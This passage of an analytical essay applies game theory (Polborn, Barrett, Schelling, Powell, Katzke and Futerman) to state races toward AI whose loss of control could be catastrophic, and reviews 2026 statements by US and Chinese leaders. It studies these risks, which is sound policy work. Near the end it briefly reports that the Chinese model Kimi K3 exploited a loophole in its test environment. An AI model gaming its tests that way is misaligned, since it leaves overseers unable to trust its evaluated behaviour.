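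The model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) comes closest to the unknown threshold described earlier. Each player decides how much its AI may do. More freedom makes the AI more useful in the competition, but if any player passes a hidden level, everyone suffers a catastrophe. In the paper's numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, so a player would accept a risk of up to about 9% to turn certain defeat into certain victory.

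Two such players can still end up running a much larger risk. The safest stable outcome carries a 6.7% risk of catastrophe if a small lead makes only a modest difference to who wins, and a 42% risk if a small lead is nearly decisive. Near that point, a player can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 57% by adding 0.4 percentage points of risk. Its rival then does the same, which returns both to an even chance but at a higher risk. The risk a state would accept in a single gamble therefore doesn't limit the risk it may reach through many small ones.

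Polborn finds that two competitors are usually more dangerous than many, because a small lead is less likely to beat many rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. These companies put a larger share into speed as their number grows. Above a critical number, they race even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

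Competition can also make developers wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a company may delay to learn from a rival's experience with similar technology. But the companies in the paper can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. A state could not rely on learning from a rival's mistake if the mistake were a permanent loss of control.

The models differ in what makes disaster more likely:

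| Model | What the risk depends on |
|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The winner's safety effort |
| Emery and colleagues | The safety effort of winner and loser |
| Stafford and colleagues | The capability a state deploys, relative to its knowledge |
| Abraham and colleagues | Speed, with a fixed cost if either country accelerates |
| Tan | Speed of deployment |
| Roussel and colleagues | Safety effort, as a choice between racing and pausing |
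| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How companies divide resources between speed and safety |
| Polborn | How much the least restricted AI may do, with a hidden threshold |
| Choi and colleagues | A fixed chance that each company's technology is unsafe |

Only the models by Polborn and by Stafford and colleagues make the risk rise with the power of the AI that a player uses. The other models explain why rivals might be hasty or careless, but they cannot show whether a state should stop at a particular capability level. That matters because a state that took every known precaution might still reach a level at which none of them worked.

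### Three in a million

Physicists in the American atomic bomb project worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoir that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, which Polborn quotes, Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the earth had been above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower.

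Rendall and colleagues discuss how officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Even a 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

If victory is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and the rival would not cause a catastrophe itself, then a state that accepts a risk of at most three in a million must value falling behind at 99.9997. A state that accepts up to 10% must value it at 90. To set the lower limit, Compton would have had to think that the difference between beating the Nazis and losing to them was tiny compared with the end of life on earth. Some of the gap between the two limits may arise because people might survive a loss of control over AI but could not survive a burning atmosphere.

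The comparison probably makes Compton look more cautious than he was. Because the calculated risk fell below his limit, nobody knows whether he would have stopped. Polborn calls the precision of the figure "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. He points to a later hydrogen bomb test that released two and a half times the predicted energy because the designers had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel. He suggests 1% might have been a more realistic estimate of the danger from the first bomb. If so, the project accepted more than 3,000 times the risk Compton said he would allow.

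Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. When a rival drops out, holding back should become almost as valuable as winning, so the risk a state will accept should fall towards zero. The project's leaders did not behave that way, which is a reason to doubt that governments in an AI race would follow the formula.

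### Who decides, what they know and what they value

A leader's interests can differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face an election every four years and may make decisions that harm the country's long-term interests. If falling behind would be worth 60 to the country but only 20 to a leader who expected to lose office over it, the leader would accept a risk of 80% where the country should accept 40%. Personal hopes could also lead a leader to accept more risk. One commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that a decision-maker might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing.

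Nobody knows the probabilities either. Suppose a government will accept a risk of up to 40% and thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. Its average estimate is 35%, so it races, with an expected payoff of 65 compared with 60 for holding back. If it could find out the true risk before deciding, it would race at 10% and hold back at 60%, for an average payoff of 75. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth a delay that reduced the payoff by up to 10 points, which a government would overlook if it only compared its average estimate with the risk it will accept.

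Errors also matter more when several states decide separately. Suppose the true risk is 50%, and each government independently estimates it at 35%, 50% or 65%, with equal probability. A government that tolerates a risk of up to 40% would race one time in three. With two such governments, the chance that at least one races is 56%. The most optimistic government would decide whether everyone faces the risk, and its optimism might simply be an error.

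The formula also gives catastrophe a finite value, but a finite value can still call for great caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of the country's economic output per head. At the same rate, a government that accepted a 40% risk of everyone's death would have to value winning, rather than falling behind, at $4 million per citizen, or more than 40 years of output per head. Even that figure is probably too low, because people usually want much more compensation for each percentage point of a large risk than of a small one.

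If a government instead treated losing control as infinitely bad, it would never race against a safe rival. But if its rival were already racing, holding back would also carry an infinite expected loss, and the government could only try to minimize the total risk. It would race whenever it believed disaster was less likely if it led than if its rival did. Two governments that each believed they were more careful than the other would then both race, however much they feared losing control.

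## How the shape of the risk changes the choice between racing and stopping

A state in a race must repeatedly choose whether to go further, and the danger of each step depends on how the risk grows with capability. A simple game shows how much this matters. States A and B start level, and each either advances its AI by one step or stops. If one ends up ahead, it gets 20 and the other gets −20. If they end up level, both get 0. If either loses control of its AI, both get −200.

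### A known threshold

Suppose both states know that AI stays controllable up to level 60 and escapes control beyond it. Below 60, each state does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, advancing yields 20 and stopping yields 0. If the rival advances, advancing yields 0 and stopping yields −20. Both states therefore race to 60. At that level the incentive is to stop, because one more step would change a state's payoff from 0 to −200.

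An agreement to stop at 60 would need very little enforcement, since neither state wants to be the first to cross. A state certain that its rival was about to cross would lose nothing more by crossing too, but it has no reason to expect a rival that understands the danger to cross. However, the states have to agree on where the threshold is. If A wrongly believed the threshold was at 70, A would advance past 60 and both states would lose control.

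### A small risk at every step

Now suppose there is no threshold, and each advance carries its own 5% risk of losing control. A state that advances alone gets

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9,

and its rival gets −29. If both advance, the total risk is 9.75% and each gets −19.5. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B stops | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −29, 9 |
| **A advances** | 9, −29 | −19.5, −19.5 |

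This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by advancing, whether B stops (9 against 0) or advances (−19.5 against −29). The same is true for B, although each would prefer both stopping to both advancing. If both advance ten times, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 64%, even though no single advance carries more than a 5% risk.

If the risk of each advance grows with capability, the states will eventually reach a point where stopping makes sense. What happens then depends on whether their accidents would have a common cause.

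### One shared threshold or separate accidents

If p is the risk of the next step, a state that advances alone gets an average of 20 − 220p, which is above zero only if p is below 1/11 (about 9.1%). Above that level, neither state wants to advance if the other stops.

If both states face the same unknown threshold, the second state to take a step adds no risk. Suppose a step carries a 15% risk and B is going to take it. A gets −30 if it also takes the step and −47 if it stays behind, so A takes it too. A would make the same choice at any risk below 100%. When the risk is above 9.1%, there are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both states stop and one where both race, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

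If accidents in the two states are independent, a state that follows its rival into the race adds a second chance of disaster. When each racing state has a 15% risk of causing a disaster, both get a payoff of −55.5 if they both race, which is worse than the −47 a state gets by stopping while its rival races. Once the risk exceeds 10%, stopping is the best choice whatever the rival does.

| Risk of the next step | Same unknown threshold | Independent accidents |
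|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1% | Both race | Both race |
| 9.1% to 10% | Both stop or both race | Both stop or both race |
| Above 10% | Both stop or both race | Both stop |

A sharp threshold does not always make restraint easier. When the next step is very dangerous and the states' accident risks are independent, each state has its own reason to stop. If they instead face a shared threshold, each needs assurance that the other will stop too.

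The 9.1% limit depends on how much a state gains by being ahead, and the 10% limit on how much it loses by falling behind. If falling behind were worth −60 instead of −20, the first limit would stay at 9.1% but the second would rise to 30%. At risks between 9.1% and 30%, states that fear defeat more than they want victory would then stop if reassured and race if not, even with independent accidents, so diplomacy could achieve most in that range.

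If the states don't know where the threshold is, they may take on a lot of risk before they can stop. Suppose they share a threshold that is equally likely to lie at any of the next 20 steps. The first step carries a 1 in 20 risk, the second 1 in 19 if the first was safe, the third 1 in 18, and so on. If the states look only one step ahead each time, they race through the first nine steps, with a total risk of 45%, before stopping together becomes stable. If researchers could show that the threshold lay within the next eight steps, the first of those steps would carry a 1 in 8 risk, and both states could stop immediately.

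Doubt about whether a threshold exists makes matters worse. If both states think there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists, the risk of each further step starts at 2.5% and never rises above 4.8%. They would never reach a point where stopping was stable, so they would take all 20 steps, with a total risk of 50%.

A shared threshold can also encourage restraint, because B can safely follow wherever A has gone and A's lead may not last. If B caught up fast enough to halve the value of the lead, A would refuse to advance alone at any risk above 4.8%. This requires B to be able to find out what A has built and copy its safeguards as well as its abilities. It also requires that A's lead not be decisive, since A could then prevent B from catching up.

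### When a mutual halt is not enough

Unlike in the cases so far, a mutual halt does not end the danger when the risk is continuing. Suppose the systems each state already runs have an independent 2% chance of escaping control every year. Even if both states halt, the chance that at least one loses control within ten years is 33%, so the halt is worth about −66 to each state instead of 0.

Both states face this background danger equally whether they advance or stop, so it reduces the difference between those choices without changing which is better. Neither state therefore becomes more careful about the next step, and a state would still advance alone at any added risk below 9.1%.

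To lower the background risk, the states would have to withdraw systems they already use. If a state that withdrew its systems ended the danger from them and lost only its position in the race, the choice between keeping and withdrawing would be the same game as before. Each state's systems carry an 18.3% risk over ten years, which is above 10%, so each should withdraw whatever the other does. But a government that looked only four years ahead would see a risk of 7.8%. If a lead was worth as much to it over four years as over ten, it would keep its systems.

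In practice, a state that withdrew would lose its place in the race, and people would also lose services they rely on. An agreement to retreat is therefore harder to reach than an agreement not to build something new. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that catastrophic risks from AI could materialise at many stages, including long after the first AI with human-level abilities. A state could therefore win the race safely and still lose control of its AI years later.

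### Barrett's theory of climate treaties

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate negotiations. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) presents a model in which each country pays for its own emission cuts, but all countries share the benefits. If the combined cuts fall short of a threshold, every country suffers a catastrophe.

When countries know the threshold and the catastrophe is bad enough, no country wants to cause it by cutting emissions too little. They face a coordination game, so a treaty only has to tell each country how much to cut. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement. When the threshold is uncertain, a country that cuts slightly less raises the expected damage only slightly. Each country is again tempted to leave the work to others, which usually turns the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about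 how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't have this effect, because the countries in Barrett's model respond only to the average damage.

Countries may fail to avoid a catastrophe even when they know the threshold. In an example with 20 countries, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50 units. Self-interest is enough to make them avoid it only if each would lose at least about 421. Between those figures, every country wants the catastrophe avoided but would rather leave the effort to the others. The harm from strict loss of control would probably exceed the higher figure, but a bounded loss, such as a month without working ports, might not.

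Barrett finds that countries can sometimes coordinate despite an uncertain threshold if the catastrophe is very large, the uncertainty is small and few countries are involved. An AI race fits the last condition better than climate change does. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that cutting emissions can be in a large emitter's own interest if the world cannot avoid the threshold without its cuts and it expects enough others to act. In a race between two states, avoiding the threshold likewise requires restraint from both.

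### The threshold experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a target for the group and announced how much they would give, but they were free to give a different amount.

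When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group contributed enough to be safe, and only one reduced the chance of the loss at all, to 93%. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups reduced the chance of the loss, but none brought it below 80%.

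The students' incentives explain the difference. In a group that has exactly 150 chips and needs 150, a student who holds back a €1 chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of that loss by only one percentage point. The student who buys it spends €1 to gain 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip pays. The ten members together gain €2, so the chip benefits the group even though its buyer loses money.

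Students also proposed larger contributions but gave less when the threshold was uncertain. The average proposal for the group rose from about 152 chips to 166, while the average contribution fell from 151 to 77. Students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Governments might likewise announce ambitious limits on AI mainly to influence their rivals.

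*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a follow-up with 500 students, varied how precisely the groups knew the threshold. The paper's theory predicted that cooperation would hold if the range of possible thresholds was no wider than 15.8 chips and fail otherwise.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
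|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140-to-160 version, every group suffered the loss. So a small increase in uncertainty was enough to ruin cooperation. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges exactly match those of the 2012 experiment, so they may come from the same groups and should not count as a second confirmation.

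People cannot learn whom to trust in a single round of play. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group contributed less than the threshold in total, its members lost 90% of whatever they had left. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, but a 42% chance when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

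That gap exaggerates how badly cooperation failed. With a range that wide, even a perfectly united group would have done best to contribute about $107 and accept a 56% risk, because reducing the risk further would have cost more than it was worth. The real groups contributed $101 on average, so they mostly did what was best for the group.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 did not help. When the warning narrowed it to $108–$132, the chance of avoiding the loss rose to 61%, but with only ten groups of each kind, the improvement could have been luck. Only two of those ten groups contributed the $132 needed to be sure of avoiding the loss, or $22 per member. A vague warning that loss of control is getting closer may therefore do little to stop a race, and even a precise one may lead states to stop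 partway through the range where they might lose control instead of before it.

### Cautious play near an unknown threshold

In Barrett's model and the experiments, a group that does nothing heads for disaster. An AI race may be different, because states that stop at a level they have already reached safely might be out of danger. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) studies a problem of this kind, in which several users draw fresh water from a reservoir. Their present use is safe, but if they draw too much, saltwater will spoil the reservoir for good, and nobody knows how much is too much. When they increase their use, they learn only whether they have crossed the threshold, not how close they are.

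Diekert finds that the users should experiment once or never. The risk of reaching a given level of use is the same in one large step as in ten small ones, and one large step brings the benefits sooner. If present use is valuable enough, nobody wants to risk it, and staying at that level is stable even though each user decides alone. If it is less valuable, they increase their use once, by more than they would have chosen together, and stay at the new level if they survive.

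States in the two-state game are also more cautious when they have more to lose. If losing control had a payoff of −400 instead of −200, neither state would advance alone at a risk above 4.8%. Governments that expect existing AI to bring great prosperity may therefore be easier to persuade to stop than governments dissatisfied with what they have.

Diekert concludes that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds no longer holds when players act over time. That is encouraging for AI, but his main model leaves out rivalry, since nobody gains by drawing more water than the others. When he adds competition for the resource itself, the threat of a threshold may no longer produce the best outcome, though the outcome can still be better than with no threshold. AI developers also cannot advance as far as they like in one step, because they need time to obtain chips and train models.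 Diekert notes that such limits lead to repeated experiments, and the 20-step example shows how much risk can build up that way.

### What carries over to AI

The reasoning about small steps carries over best to AI, because it does not depend on anything specific to the climate. If one more advance adds only a little danger, the danger will not deter a state that gains from advancing. In the two-state game, mutual restraint is stable at the near edge of the danger zone if the zone is less than 11 steps wide. This limit corresponds to the 15.8 chips in the experiment.

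These limits depend on the stakes, which were low in the experiments. The limit of 15.8 chips is proportional to the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would have been 158 chips, and the theory would have predicted that groups could cooperate even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Likewise, if losing control were 100 times as bad as falling behind instead of ten times, the two states could stop at the edge of a danger zone up to 101 steps wide. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that states would ignore an uncertain threshold if they believed that crossing it could kill everyone, though they are better evidence about governments that regard loss of control as damaging but survivable.

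Other differences make the AI case harder. Students who contributed less saved money, but they did not win a prize or gain power over the group. All the students saw one another's pledges, learned what everyone had contributed, and knew the range in which the threshold could lie. Rival states hide their progress and may disagree about whether there is a threshold. Unlike the students, their leaders also answer to generals, companies or voters.

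Having only two players could help or hurt. If one state detects cheating, it knows immediately who cheated. But in the 2012 experiment, two groups missed the known threshold, in each case because one of the group's ten students contributed far less than promised. If one of two states broke an agreement, the other could do nothing on its own side to make up for it.

### Which pictures favour an agreement

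A sharp threshold favours agreement only if both states know roughly where it is, agree on its location and believe that crossing it would be disastrous for themselves. They could then compete up to that point without much need for inspections, because a state that cheated by crossing it would harm itself too. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, it favours racing instead, and the states might race past it.

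If the risk grows gradually, a state has reason to race while each step carries a small risk and to stop once the risk per step is large. If accidents are independent, it may then stop even without an agreement. The danger is that the risk at any one step might never become large enough to make a state stop. The extreme case is a slow decline in which each act of delegation reduces control only slightly.

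When the risk is too small to deter racing, states would have to add a penalty. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. In the game with a 5% risk, a penalty of 10 would cut the payoff from advancing alone from 9 to −1, and both states could safely stop. But if the rival detected only half of all secret advances, the penalty would have to exceed 18. Inspections therefore matter much more when the risk grows gradually, or when the threshold is highly uncertain, than when both states know where the threshold is.

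Uncertainty about where the threshold lies encourages racing, but uncertainty about who would win discourages it, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of a reward. With the level of uncertainty about the winner described earlier, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that two equal states will each pause, even if the other races, only when losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good. If that uncertainty doubles, about 2.2 times is enough.

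States may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A thinks the next step carries a 2% risk and B thinks it carries 15%. A will advance whatever B does. If B believes they share a threshold, it will advance too, because following A adds no risk and staying behind would weaken it. The more confident state then sets the pace for both. If B believes accidents are independent, it will stop and accept falling behind, but A's advance will still expose B to a risk it considers far too high.

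## Racing as a contest over who will accept more risk

A state facing a risk it considers too high has reason to make concessions to end it. Its rival might notice this and take risks on purpose, hoping the more frightened side will give way.

Governments faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Neither superpower could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because it would destroy itself too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can instead begin something that might end in disaster and leave its opponent to stop it. The threat "row, or I'll drown us both" is hard to believe, but it becomes more convincing if the person making it starts rocking the boat. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he described nuclear crises as competitions in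 risk-taking, won by the side willing to bear more of the shared danger.

His purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a small known chance of setting off a total war. The owner cannot switch it off until the other side meets his demands. The risk has to be moderate because it starts before the opponent has had time to comply. At 1% a week, an opponent who needs a month to withdraw faces a risk of about 4%, while one who holds out for a year faces about 41%.

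Schelling also distinguishes preventing an action from stopping one already under way. A state trying to prevent an action can make its threat and wait, but a state trying to stop one often has to start the harm first and continue until the other side complies. A threat meant to make a rival halt an existing AI programme would be of this second, more dangerous kind.

### Why the brink has to be a slope

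Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people often picture. Nobody on the slope can be sure how likely they are to slip. In *Arms and Influence* he imagines two climbers roped together near a cliff. If the edge is clearly marked, the ground is firm and neither climber gets dizzy, one cannot frighten the other by walking up to it.

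The same is true of a known capability threshold. If both states know that AI escapes control above level 60, a state that advances to 59 puts no pressure on its rival, because the rival expects it to stop there. The advancing state could threaten to go on to 61, but that would again be a threat of deliberate ruin.

If the threshold is unknown, a state can put pressure on its rival by advancing, because each new step might be the fatal one. But the pressure lasts only while the state keeps advancing. Once it stops without disaster, its rival faces no further danger from that threshold. A continuing risk is more like Schelling's box, since it lasts until someone withdraws the systems that cause it. A slow decline of control would produce little pressure, because a country that becomes too dependent on its own AI mostly harms itself.

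### Powell's model

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models in the 1980s. In a typical version, two states take turns, and each can yield, raise the risk or attack. A state's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it would run to prevail instead of yielding:

R = (w − s)/(w − d),

where w is the value of prevailing, s the value of yielding and d the value of disaster. If d is zero, this is the same as the risk tolerance of a state whose rival's AI is safe.

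Suppose two states, A and B, each value prevailing at 100 and disaster at 0. Yielding is worth 40 to A and 70 to B, so A would accept up to a 60% risk of disaster to prevail, and B up to 30%. They take turns, starting with B, and on each turn a state either yields or takes a step that might cause disaster. The first step carries a 10% risk, the second 20%, the third 30%, and so on.

If B knows A's resolve, it yields at once, and neither state runs any risk. Now suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is too cautious to take the 20% step. B's first step is then worth

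0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 70) = 74,

which is more than the 70 it would get by yielding, so B takes the step. But A is in fact determined and takes the 20% step, after which B yields. A wins, as it would have done if B had yielded at the start, but together they have run a 28% risk of disaster.

In Powell's models, states run risks like this because they are unsure of each other's resolve. The less determined state can win if its opponent overestimates its resolve, so both have reason to look tougher than they are.

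Leaders may accept very large risks in such a contest. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three to one-in-two chance of becoming a nuclear war. The estimate was only Kennedy's impression, and he ran the risk for less than two weeks. The risk fell sharply once the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles.

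### How well an AI race fits

In a nuclear crisis, a state raises the danger to get something else from its rival, such as access to Berlin. A state that cuts safety testing in an AI race does so to build its AI sooner, and would do so even if its rival could not see. A 2015 model by Powell comes closer to this, because a state that uses more military force is more likely to win a limited war but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. More capable AI might likewise bring both a better chance of winning and a higher risk of disaster. Even in Powell's model, though, the danger ends when one side gives in, which may not be true of an AI race.

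An AI race may stay dangerous after one side drops out, because the winner still has to build the AI. Suppose two rival states, A and B, are racing, and each has an even chance of winning. B values a safe victory of its own at 100, a safe victory for A at 70 and disaster at 0. If the risk of disaster is 30% when both race, staying in is worth 59.5 to B. If A would slow down once B dropped out, cutting the risk to 10%, dropping out would be worth 63, so B should do it. But if the risk fell only to 20%, dropping out would be worth 56, and B should keep racing.

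To make B yield, A therefore has to convince B that the race is dangerous and that A would be much more careful after winning. The second claim is hard to make convincing. If A is the United States, its AI companies would still face pressure from each other after China withdrew, unless the American government restrained them. The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent, because its leaders carried on after Germany's defeat was clear.

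Pressure also depends on what the rival believes. If B thinks AI cannot escape control, it will value staying in the race at 85 and will not yield. Powell's contest favors the state that has more to lose by yielding, but an AI race may favor the state that understands the danger least. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a government that does not believe in the danger from one that is willing to face it, so a privately worried government has some reason to sound dismissive.

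Schelling's threats work because the threatening state cannot fully control the danger. Racing to build AI is similar in this respect, since no government can now guarantee that a much more capable AI would remain under control. But unlike the owner of Schelling's box, a government cannot tell its rival how large the risk is.

### The Manhattan Trap

Those who argue for racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that governments know this and care most about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would defeat its own purpose.

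One argument is that a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap in capability. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or could see the advantage coming and interfere. But a sudden leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The leap that would make the race worth winning would therefore also make losing control more likely and more damaging. This is a strong reply to someone who expects total dominance, but a weaker one to a government that wants only a modest economic or military lead, which gradual progress could provide.

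Katzke and Futerman see two other dangers. A rival that saw such an advantage coming might go to war to prevent it, and the few people in charge of a successful project might gain enough power to end democracy at home. They think a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if it can hide its project, its rivals do not understand the stakes, or its rivals expect to win. In the last case, the race must be so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

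Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would need to think the chance was better than even. The two sides therefore need less trust when mutual restraint is much better than racing. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to supply that trust, partly because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But it seems doubtful that the two would be easy to tell apart now that the companies building the most advanced AI also sell it to the public.

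One of their own examples shows why a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about its own survival would consider a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, so it would choose the 10% risk.

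A government with those values would never give way in Schelling's contest, because yielding to a rival that was certain to win would be as bad as the disaster. In 1962 the Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba and remain a superpower. If the winner of an AI race would dominate everyone else completely, the loser could not expect to keep a comparable position, so the shared risk of racing would not pressure it to stop.

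### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if only it races, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They argue that people who favour racing have two of these values wrong.

The dangers of a mutual race lower its value from 2 to 1. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Much safety research is also useful only if developers can stop when a test reveals a problem, and a race makes stopping harder. Diplomacy, such as negotiating an agreement that removes the loser's reason to start a war, also takes time, which faster AI research does not provide.

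They lower the payoff for racing while the other state does not from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance. A state might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal its models before it got that far. They say that with these changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is only just true by their own numbers. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So if its choice doesn't affect what the rival does, a state with any doubt that the rival will hold back does better to race.

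Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a state's holding back makes its rival less likely to race, and their case depends on this. If the rival is certain to race when the state does, holding back is the better choice provided it lowers the chance that the rival races to below two thirds. The exact figure means little because they intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but a moderate influence on the rival could be enough. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

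Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect one state's recklessness to make its rival race, because the rival becomes more afraid of falling behind. In a contest over who will accept more risk, that recklessness would instead make the rival give way.

### What leaders said in 2026

Xi Jinping has spoken of a shared danger more clearly than Donald Trump. In June he warned of a "loss of control" over AI, and a month later he said countries must work together to keep it under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. A column in Mint reports that he made a similar point to Trump directly. In September China published a new version of its AI safety framework, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. The framework also appeared in English, so Beijing may have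 been partly addressing foreign readers.

Yet Beijing rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that it sees them as an American attempt to stay dominant. That suspicion has some basis. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress, he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies. Chinese officials could reasonably hear this as a request to accept second place. In Powell's models, states bluff by exaggerating their willingness to face danger, but Chinese officials seem to suspect Americans of exaggerating the danger itself.

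Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" in mid-September, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American than Chinese. All three described a plain race. Cruz did joke about the danger, but he used it as a reason to build the robots first, not as a way to make China stop.

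Trump's dismissal could be a show of nerve, since he had discussed guardrails with Xi and agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents later that month. A simpler explanation is that he doubts the danger or dislikes regulation. American policy also has not consistently looked like an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

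Mint reported that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worried American companies. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. He may have meant only that people cannot study the dangers of systems they do not have, and Huawei also benefits when Chinese companies build more AI. Still, business leaders who do not yet feel the danger are under no pressure from it to slow down.

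That could change soon. Mint reports that a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a loophole in its test environment. Roussel and colleagues argue that states act on how harmful they believe losing control would be, and that this perceived harm is growing. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though American polls are weak evidence of opinion in Beijing. Stronger fear would make shared risk more effective as pressure, but it would also make a mutual halt more attractive.

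### What would show a true contest

A state in a plain race and a state in a contest of risk-taking might both skip the same safety test, but they would tell their rival different things and respond differently when the rival slowed down.

| | Plain race | Contest in risk-taking | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state does about its own safety failures | Hides them | Makes sure its rival sees them | Reports them so that both can learn |
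| What it asks of its rival | Nothing | To give way, after which the risk will end | To stop at the same time |
| What it does if its rival slows down | Keeps its lead | Reduces the risk | Slows down too |

The clearest evidence of a contest would be a government accepting a risk that did nothing to speed up its AI development. For example, it might announce that it would run its most powerful systems with less monitoring until its rival agreed to a limit on training. Records of private meetings could also help if they showed that officials gave way because they feared the other side's AI would escape, not because they were short of money or chips.

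None of the leaders quoted here made an offer or a threat of that kind. American politicians mostly cited China as a reason to hurry, while Chinese officials warned about losing control and refused to slow down. These statements are consistent with an ordinary race in which one side, and perhaps both, partly recognises a shared danger.

Mistaking such a race for a contest over who will accept more risk would be dangerous. A government that kept racing because it expected fear to make its rival stop might wait in vain, since a rival that saw no danger would have no reason to stop.

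## Deterrence triggered by fully automated AI research

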